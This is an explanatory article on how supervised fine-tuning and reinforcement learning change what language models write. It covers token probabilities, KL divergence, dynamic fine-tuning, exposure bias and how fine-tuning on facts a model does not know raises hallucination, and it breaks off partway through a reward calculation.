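# Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning as Ways to Control What Language Models Write

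## How a language model writes and how each method changes it

Developers mainly use two methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to change what a language model writes after pretraining, its first, large round of training. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which predicts how a text is likely to continue. A base model holds a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the base version of GPT-3 may continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because such a question is likely to come from an exam paper.

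Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the model's training with *demonstrations*, which are example replies that a person or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the replies itself. A person, a program or another model scores each reply, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### Tokens and the probability of a reply

A language model writes text one *token* at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and the text written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call the model a *policy*, written π, when they treat it as a rule that assigns these probabilities. The software running the model draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the text reaches the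 maximum length the model can take in. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different replies, and training changes the probabilities used in the draws.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the reply, $y_t$ for its token number $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one and $T$ for the number of tokens:

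$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Take the prompt "What is 6 × 7?" and a rather weak toy model that can write only five replies.

| Reply | Text | Description | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The answer is 42. | correct, plain English | 0.20 |
| B | 42 | correct, terse | 0.10 |
| C | 答案 is 42. | correct, mixed English and Chinese | 0.02 |
| D | The answer is 48. | wrong, plain English | 0.60 |
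| E | I like trains. | off-topic | 0.08 |

(A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of replies and gives almost none of them exactly zero.) Replies A and D differ by a single token, which makes one right and the other wrong. Suppose the model starts with "The" with probability 0.80 and always continues with "answer is". It then gives "42" a probability of 0.25 and "48" a probability of 0.75. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 for A and 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 for D.

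Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* (CoT) comes out of the same loop as everything else, but it helps to keep it apart from the answer on paper. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, treat a reply as a pair: a chain of thought $z$ and a final answer $a$. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every chain of thought that could come before it:

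$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, z)$$

Very different reasoning texts can contribute to the same sum. A, B and C are a small example, since all three texts lead to the same answer.

### The two objectives

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal of SFT as

$$\text{minimise over } \theta: \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell_\theta(x,y)\,\big], \qquad \text{where } \ell_\theta(x,y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

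Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts with their demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that collection. The loss on a single demonstration, $\ell_\theta(x,y)$, is zero when the model is certain to write that demonstration and grows without limit as the probability of writing it falls towards zero. If reply A is the demonstration, the starting loss is $-\ln 0.20 \approx 1.61$. Raising A's probability to 0.50 lowers the loss to 0.69, and the loss reaches zero only when the model answers this prompt with exactly A every time. Pretraining uses the same formula, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that in fine-tuning, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model practises answering questions rather than predicting what users will ask.

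The goal of RL is

$$\text{maximise over } \theta: \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

The *scalar reward* $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the whole reply, and the sum weights each possible reply's reward by the probability that the model writes it. The dataset now supplies only the prompts. The model under training, $\pi_\theta$, writes the replies, called *rollouts*, so the text that RL trains on changes as the model does. If the reward is 1 for a final answer of 42 and 0 for anything else, the toy model starts with an expected reward of 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.32. Its expected reward reaches the maximum of 1 once it stops writing D and E, however it divides its probability among A, B and C.

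Rewards come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of replies, train a second model to predict those choices, and use its score as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, as in the toy example. Nobody can average over every possible reply, so the training software draws a few rollouts per prompt and estimates the average from those. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of the others for the same prompt.

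### On-policy and off-policy text

Text is *on-policy* if the current model wrote it and *off-policy* if it came from somewhere else. Ordinary SFT uses off-policy text, and the form of RL described above uses on-policy text. Lambert notes that researchers working on preference tuning often also count text from a slightly earlier checkpoint of the same model as on-policy.

The distinction matters in practice because in RL a model gets feedback only on what it writes. Reply C has a probability of 0.02, so the chance of it appearing at least once in a batch of eight rollouts is about 15%. A batch without C gives RL no direct evidence about it. With SFT, a developer can train the model on C from the first step and repeat it as often as needed.

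Off-policy text has a different weakness, which *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes as compounding error. The model practises on partial texts that a stronger writer produces. When it makes an early mistake that the stronger writer never makes, it has to continue from a partial text unlike any it has practised on. The post compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose board positions a novice will rarely reach. It compares RL to playing one's own games without a coach and being told only who won.

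### KL divergence

Both methods move a policy from one set of probabilities to another, and researchers usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order, because the weights in the sum come from the first distribution. Suppose the only two outcomes are a full-sentence answer and a bare number. $P$ gives each a probability of 0.5, while $Q$ gives the sentence 0.9 and the number 0.1.

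- $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$
- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$

The gap widens as $Q$'s probability for the bare number falls. With $Q$ at 0.99 and 0.01, the first value is 1.61 and the second is 0.64. If $Q$ gives the bare number zero probability, the first value is infinite and the second is 0.69. So with $P$ as the target and $Q$ as the model, the *forward* direction, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, heavily penalizes the model for never writing something that the target writes. The *reverse* direction, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, penalizes omissions lightly, but heavily penalizes text that the model writes and the target almost never does.

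KL divergence enters RL directly. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a fixed earlier copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy near that copy. Lambert uses this to match the two methods to the two directions. Minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the forward KL from the distribution behind the demonstrations to the model, because the two quantities differ only by a constant. Maximising reward minus the penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model to a particular target:

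$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

That target is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards replies that earn more.

This correspondence depends on the KL penalty. When $\beta$ is zero, the formula is undefined and RL has no single target distribution, only a reward to raise. For example, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran their RL experiments in *RL's Razor* with no explicit KL term. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) puts less weight on the direction of the KL for a different reason. It argues that it matters more whether the partial texts in the demonstrations resemble the ones the model reaches by itself.

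Researchers also use KL to evaluate models after training. Sullivan and Koller measure language drift as the KL from human language to the model, and Shenfeld and colleagues relate forgetting to the KL from the starting model to the trained one. Both put the fixed distribution (human language or the starting model) first, so a model scores badly if it stops writing things that the fixed distribution still produces.

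### Three differences that often travel together

At least three things change at once when a developer switches between SFT and RL, so a gap between the methods in an experiment is not enough on its own to identify which change caused it.

*Who wrote the training text.* This is the on-policy and off-policy distinction.

*How fine the signal is.* The SFT loss adds up one term per token. For demonstration A, the starting loss of 1.61 is made up of 0.22 for "The", 1.39 for "42" and nothing for the tokens the model was already sure of. RL with a reward on the final answer assigns one number to the whole of A, which doesn't show which token earned it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) notes that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per reply, however long the reply is. (For the toy model, which is right 32% of the time, it carries about 0.90 bits.) The paper also argues that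 this sparseness is partly an advantage. Over many rollouts, features that affect the reward stay correlated with it and the rest average out, whereas SFT fits both the useful parts of a demonstration and its incidental details because it can't separate them.

CSET points out that standard SFT gives developers no way to train a model to avoid especially bad outputs. Training on output A lowers the probability of output D only because probabilities must add up to one, and nothing in the data marks D as worse than output B. In RL, when the model writes D and gets a lower reward than usual for that prompt, the update directly reduces D's probability.

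These differences can vary independently. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods to separate the effect of whose replies the model trains on from the effect of training against wrong replies. GRPO trains on the model's own replies and makes the wrong ones less likely. A variant they call 1–0 Reinforce learns only from the model's own correct replies. The other two methods are off-policy. Plain SFT uses only correct demonstrations, while SimPO contrasts each correct demonstration with a wrong reply from an outside model. The fineness of the signal can also vary separately. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the reply and a stronger teacher model grades every token, so the text is on-policy and the signal is as fine as in SFT.

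| Method | Who wrote the text | Signal | Pushes bad text down directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | someone else | per token | no |
| SimPO | someone else | per pair of replies | yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | the model | per reply | no |
| RL with GRPO | the model | per reply | yes |
| On-policy distillation | the model | per token | yes |

### How developers combine the methods

Developers of large models usually use both SFT and RL, and SFT nearly always goes first. In Lambert's summary of the InstructGPT recipe that OpenAI published in 2022, SFT on about 10,000 demonstrations taught the model the question-and-answer format, and RLHF followed. DeepSeek alternated the two methods to train DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model: SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, a long run of RLVR, SFT on about 800,000 samples (many of them filtered outputs of the RL-trained model), and then more RL.

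Several 2026 pipelines train specialist models and then distill them into one. The developers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained specialists in fields such as mathematics or coding with SFT and then RL with GRPO, and used on-policy distillation to train one model from all of them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same final step with twelve specialists, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also uses SFT, then RLVR, then distillation from several teachers. The order after SFT isn't settled, though, as *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts on-policy distillation second and RL last.

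Developers also disagree about how much SFT should do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short SFT phase that sets the format of replies and tool calls and introduces some reasoning behaviour, before RL develops the model's abilities. The Solar Open 2 team instead designed its SFT stage to cover the full range of reasoning and agent tasks intended for the model.

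## What the supervised loss controls, token by token

Each step of supervised fine-tuning starts with a prompt and its demonstration. Suppose the demonstration for "What is 6 × 7?" is reply A, "The answer is 42." The training software gives the model the prompt and the reply together and reads its prediction at every position in the reply. The model predicts "The" from the prompt, "answer" from the prompt plus "The", and so on to the end. The earlier tokens always come from the demonstration rather than text the model generates, so even if the model would have chosen "48" after "The answer is", it makes its next prediction from "The answer is 42". Researchers call this *teacher forcing*.

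### How one step changes the probabilities

A model computes its probabilities from *logits*, which are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, so raising one logit takes probability away from every other token. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, derive how a training loss moves these scores. For the ordinary SFT loss, one step moves the logit of token $i$ at position $t$ in proportion to

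$$\mathbf{1}[i = y_t] - \pi(i \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the target minus the probability. The target is 1 for the demonstration's token and 0 for every other token.

Demonstration A starts with "The". The toy model from the previous section gives "The" a probability of 0.80, so its logit gets a push of +0.20. The other possible openings get −0.10 ("42"), −0.02 ("答案") and −0.08 ("I"). The model gives "answer" and "is" a probability of 1 each, so the logits at those two positions get no push. At the next position, "42" gets +0.75 and "48" gets −0.75.

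The overall effect is easier to see if we treat each of the five replies as a single option with its own logit. The last column shows the probabilities after one small step (step size 0.1).

| Reply | Probability | Push on the logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The answer is 42. | 0.200 | +0.80 | 0.221 |
| B: 42 | 0.100 | −0.10 | 0.101 |
| C: 答案 is 42. | 0.020 | −0.02 | 0.020 |
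| D: The answer is 48. | 0.600 | −0.60 | 0.577 |
| E: I like trains. | 0.080 | −0.08 | 0.081 |

B and C are just as correct as A, but their logits fall along with those of the wrong replies. Their probabilities rise slightly at first only because D loses so much probability, which the softmax redistributes among all the other replies, including the off-topic E. Once A reaches about 0.27, B starts to lose probability too. If training continues on A alone, the probability of every other reply approaches zero.

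A real model doesn't have a separate score for each reply to each prompt. The same parameters produce all of its predictions, so a step on one prompt also changes the replies to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for this effect on the first token of a reply. If the model trains on prompt $x$ with a small learning rate $\eta$, its log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ change by about

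$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x')\; \mathcal{K}(x', x)\; \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the push described above with its sign reversed. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the logits on $x$ and $x'$ depend on the same parameters, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. When $\mathcal{K}$ is large, what the model learns from one prompt carries over to the other, whether or not the developer wanted it to.

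### Copying proportions

Now suppose 70% of the demonstrations for this prompt are reply A and 30% are reply B. The average push on each reply is its share of the demonstrations minus its current probability. At the start, this is +0.50 for A and +0.20 for B. Both pushes reach zero only when the model writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The average loss is then 0.61, the lowest possible.

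With enough data and a model able to fit it, SFT reproduces whatever mixture the demonstrations contain. This gives developers close control over anything they can show in text, such as wording, layout, language, length, or how often the model hedges. If they want every reply to open with a one-line summary in French, they can write the demonstrations that way, without needing a program that can recognise a good summary. Demonstrations in ordinary language also keep the model's writing close to ordinary language. But SFT also copies proportions that nobody chose. If a tenth of the demonstrations contain a formatting mistake, a model with the lowest loss makes that mistake a tenth of the time.

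### What a demonstration leaves out

The size of the push on each token depends only on how improbable the token is under the model, and nothing in a demonstration marks which tokens matter. In demonstration C, for example, the toy model already gives probability 1 to every token after "答案", so the entire push, +0.98, goes to the choice of language and none to the arithmetic.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models on worked mathematics solutions and excluding from the loss every token that the model gave a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.67 over five mathematics benchmarks with the ordinary loss and 38.16 with the improbable tokens excluded. On this kind of data, much of the training signal came from tokens that the model was better off not copying. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues on similar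 grounds that SFT should not weight all tokens equally. Jiang and colleagues describe one alternative, Token Cleaning, which estimates how much each token contributes to the model's updates and removes the uninformative ones. All such methods need weights from a source outside the demonstration. Low probability is only a rough guide, because an improbable token may be an arbitrary choice of phrase or the fact that the model most needs to learn.

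SFT also can't give credit for an equally good alternative to the demonstration. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) had the model write eight replies per prompt and rewarded each reply for how close its meaning was to the demonstration's, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. Under such a reward, B could score nearly as well as A. In one comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instruction following, to 26.34%, against 21.01% for SFT on the same data. But with a different set of demonstrations, SFT raised the same model's score on the HumanEval coding test from 56.71 to 65.24, while the similarity reward left it at 56.71. The similarity reward also trained the model on its own replies instead of the demonstrations, so we can't tell whether credit for paraphrases caused the AlpacaEval gain.

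SFT can discourage bad replies only by leaving them out of the data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains why including them and reversing the sign of the update can backfire, which it calls the squeezing effect. Suppose a developer pushes down E, the reply about trains. E's logit changes by −0.92, and the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.60 for D, 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.02 for C. After one step of size 1, E's probability drops from 0.08 to 0.02, but D, the wrong answer, rises from 0.60 to 0.73, and A falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The less likely the unwanted reply was to begin with, the more strongly the update concentrates probability on the reply that was already most likely.

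### SFT as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward

It is possible to rewrite the SFT update as an RL update, and doing so shows how the two methods differ on unlikely text. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the standard RL gradient, which averages over the model's own replies and weights each by its reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

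SFT on a demonstration $y^\star$ moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)$, with no averaging over the model's replies. To write this as such an average, multiply and divide by the probability of the reply:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

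Every term in the sum except the one for $y^\star$ is zero, and in that one the probabilities cancel. Comparing the two formulas gives the implicit reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

A reply gets a reward only if it matches the demonstration exactly, and the reward is larger the less likely the model was to write that reply. In the toy example, the reward for matching is 5 if the demonstration is A, 10 if it is B and 50 if it is C. The model would write C only 2% of the time, so C's total weight is 0.02 × 50 = 1, the same as any other demonstration's. An ordinary RL reward of 1 for an exact match would give C a weight of only 0.02.

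Jiang and colleagues conclude from this identity that SFT is a special case of RL. That is true of a single update, but the reward changes whenever the model does. In the 70/30 mixture, the reward for A is 0.70 divided by the model's probability of writing A, and the reward for B is 0.30 divided by its probability of writing B. As A becomes more common, its reward shrinks, and the two rewards are equal exactly when the model writes A 70% of the time. If the rewards were instead fixed at 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, the model would maximise its reward by writing A every time.

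Wu and colleagues see the factor $1/\pi$ as a defect. They argue that it makes updates too large when the model assigns a demonstration low probability, which destabilizes training and hurts performance on new problems. The formula from Li and colleagues suggests a milder reading. The push on the demonstration token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so it can never exceed 1, and the factor $1/\pi$ only compensates for how rarely the model would have written that token. On this reading, SFT gives unlikely tokens close to the maximum push, while RL gives them almost none.

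The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), cancels the factor. It multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol sg (for "stop gradient") means the software treats the probability as a constant weight when it computes the update. With this weight, the push on the demonstration's token changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$.

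| Model's probability for the token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The two losses are almost identical for a token to which the model already assigns a high probability, but they differ by a factor of 100 for a token with a probability of 0.01.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92 over five benchmarks before training, 18.01 after SFT and 31.58 after DFT. SFT made some results worse. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.68 before training, 2.48 after SFT and 8.56 after DFT. Weighting by the probability of the whole reply instead of each token did not help, because almost any long reply has a minuscule probability. The smaller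 model averaged 15.75 with that method.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write its own solutions and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Training on these gave an average score of 23.97 with the ordinary loss and 35.43 with DFT. Both runs used the same text, so the weighting must account for the difference. Some of the gain may come from sharper probabilities rather than better reasoning. The evaluation sampled replies from the models' unadjusted probabilities, and a model that gives less weight to improbable tokens makes fewer errors when sampled this way.

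The same formula means that DFT teaches the model little from text it considers very unlikely. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with an essentially equivalent loss in a study of 27 benchmarks. They ranked tasks by the average probability the model gave to the training text before training. This was about 0.8 for mathematics, where the DFT-like loss did better, and about 0.5 for medical reasoning, where the two losses tied. It was about 0.01 for puzzles about letters drawn out of text characters, which were rare in pretraining, and there ordinary SFT did better. So SFT's extra weight on unlikely tokens hurts when the model already writes good answers and the demonstration differs from them in arbitrary ways, but it is essential when the demonstration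 contains something new.

### Errors on the model's own text

The compounding error that Thinking Machines describes is a concern with teacher forcing. Researchers call the underlying mismatch between the training text and the model's own text *exposure bias*.

The simplest version of the worry is a short calculation. Suppose a model makes an error with a probability of 0.001 at each token, independently of what came before. It then gets through 1,000 tokens without an error 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find the length $H_s$ that a model completes without error with probability $s$, if it gets each step right with probability $p$:

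$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, this gives 693 tokens at an error rate of 0.001 and 1,386 tokens at half that rate, so a small reduction in the error rate per token allows a much longer output.

The formula assumes that every error is fatal, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject all three. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and argue that most errors on the other tokens, such as a different synonym, do no harm. If only 90 of the 1,000 tokens can ruin the reply, the chance of success rises from 37% to 91%. Their paper draws on other people's results and doesn't test its error model on any benchmark, so how the chance of success actually changes with length is still an open question.

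This arithmetic applies to every model that writes one token at a time, including those trained with RL. The problem specific to teacher forcing is that one error may make further errors *more likely*. The toy model's demonstrations don't cover whether to carry on after "The answer is 48" or to stop and correct the error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed the worst case for imitation learning in general. If a learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step while it is on the demonstrator's path, and can recover from each error, a task of $T$ steps will have about $\varepsilon T$ bad steps on average. But if one error can spoil all the steps after it, the expected total can grow as fast as $\varepsilon T^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and no recovery, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 5 in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples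 the number of spoiled steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this quadratic bound is tight, because some problems with only three states reach it.

They also show that the bound needn't apply to the loss that language models use. The older analysis counts the steps at which the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator. The logarithmic loss instead fits the probability of whole demonstrations, and this lets Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator *anywhere* in the sequence. Up to the first disagreement, the learner's text and the demonstrator's text are identical. The chance of ever disagreeing is therefore the same whether one follows the demonstrator's text, as in training, or the learner's own, as in use. For a demonstrator that always responds in the same way, the expected shortfall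 in reward is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R \,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the highest total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could end up with, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The length $T$ doesn't appear in the guarantee.

This result holds when the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly, uses the same parameters at every step, and receives a total reward within a fixed range. Language models meet the second condition; without it, $|\Pi|$ grows with length. The third is met when a whole reply gets one score. Human writers also don't respond the same way every time. For variable demonstrators, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, with $1/\sqrt{n}$, and if every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. In the worst case,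 no imitation method avoids this, even one that consults the demonstrator during training.

Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly matched the theory. Imitators of a simulated walking robot and an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks. But in a small language task, where a model had to close open brackets in the right order, imitation got worse as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex demonstrator, which gives the learner more to fit.

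The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the learner can represent the demonstrator, because developers often train small models on text from much larger ones. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that when this condition fails, minimising the logarithmic loss can select a setting whose distance from the demonstrator grows in proportion to the length of the text, even if the learner's best available setting is close to the demonstrator. They prove that every method that adds up a loss per token has this problem in the worst case, including methods that apply the loss to the learner's own text. A different estimator avoids the problem in principle, but computing it is impractical.

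### What measurements on language models show

Measuring exposure bias requires separating the error caused by the model's own text from its ordinary prediction error. *DistillLens* (2026) does this for a student model that learns from a teacher model, using a metric called excess accumulated error. The metric adds up the gap between the two models' predictions over text the student wrote, then subtracts the total that would accumulate if the student always continued the teacher's text. The remainder is due to the student's own text. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that handle images and text, using 1,000 held-out examples with replies of more than 100 tokens. The accumulated error was larger on the student's own text, and the difference grew with length.

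In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied long chains of thought by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning by larger models. They compared the fine-tuned model's next-token predictions after its own text with its predictions after the teacher's text, and the KL divergence between the two grew with length. This is weaker evidence, because even a perfect model would predict different next tokens once the two texts differ. The teacher's predictions diverged in the same way.

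Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Much larger models remained accurate when given a long, correct record, but a record full of errors still made them less accurate.

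How much this happens depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the model could maintain a counter that it only had to increase by one each turn, where it had failed to maintain the running total.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which RL had trained to reason before answering, didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL may have made the models less likely to continue whatever pattern is in the record, or the models may work out each turn afresh because the record leaves out their earlier reasoning. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RL itself prevents the effect. It also isn't a direct test of SFT, because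 it tracks accuracy over turns in a conversation, not tokens in a reply.

Reasoning models trained with RL still make more mistakes as tasks get longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models on repetitive tasks such as long arithmetic. A formula with two parameters, roughly a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, predicted most of the decline in accuracy. They attribute the decline to small errors in the attention mechanism that add up until they cross a threshold. If that is right, some errors in long outputs come from how the model computes each token, and training the model on its own text may not remove them.

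## What a model learns from the choice of demonstrations

An SFT step on one prompt also changes the model's replies to other prompts, so two datasets whose demonstrations look equally sound individually can lead to very different behaviour on prompts that appear in neither. The datasets often differ in something that no single demonstration states, such as whether the model already knew the answers or what sort of writer would give them.

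### Facts the model doesn't know

Suppose a demonstration answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". A model that already associates Benedict with the county learns to give a short answer, while a model with no information about Benedict learns to name a county anyway. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that SFT on facts a model lacks teaches it to *hallucinate*, or state false things as fact. Fact-checking the demonstrations doesn't solve this, because a true answer can still be new to the model. Conversely, if a human writer puts "I don't know" where the model could have answered correctly, the demonstration teaches the model to withhold information it has.

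In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with questions built from Wikidata facts. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they first put each one to it in ten different prompts, and for each prompt collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. A question counted as HighlyKnown if the most likely answer was right in all ten prompts, MaybeKnown if it was right in only some of them, WeaklyKnown if only randomly sampled answers were ever right, and Unknown if every answer was wrong. The Benedict question was Unknown; the model's answers included Louisiana and New Mexico.

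They then varied the share of Unknown questions in a training set of fixed size and measured accuracy on questions about other facts. The training data couldn't supply those answers, so a fall in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. At the point where it scored best on held-out questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the Known answers and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown questions from the training set made almost no difference to a model stopped at that point. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every training answer, and the Unknown ones had done real damage. A simple regression described the pattern well:

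$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two $N$s count the training answers that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the questions are Unknown, a model that has learned only the Known half should score about 40.6. Once it learns the Unknown half too, its score should drop to 36.4.

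The damage is clearer when the model is trained on one category at a time. The last two columns cover only test questions that the model answered correctly in all ten prompts before training.

| Training questions | All test questions, early stop | All, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, early stop | HighlyKnown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
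| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over the Unknown questions, the model got wrong nearly half of the facts it had previously recalled most reliably, even though every answer in its training data was true. The best training set was MaybeKnown, presumably because it trained the model to retrieve facts that it had retrieved only some of the time.

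Later work has looked at what the model learns instead of the facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews findings that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its training data answered such questions, and that it becomes more likely to produce names from newly learned answers, even in unrelated contexts.

The format of the new facts matters too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares two formats for teaching Anthropic's Claude models the contents of their *constitution*, the company's description of how Claude should behave and why. The first was a set of documents about the constitution, written in the style of pretraining text. The second converted each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with lightly rephrased text from the document. Models trained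 on the documents recalled more and hallucinated less than models trained on the chats. The researchers suggest that a model can take the chats as evidence that the assistant makes things up when asked about this topic, which is close to Schulman's argument.

Schulman's proposed remedy was RL with a reward that depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, so it pays only when

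$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

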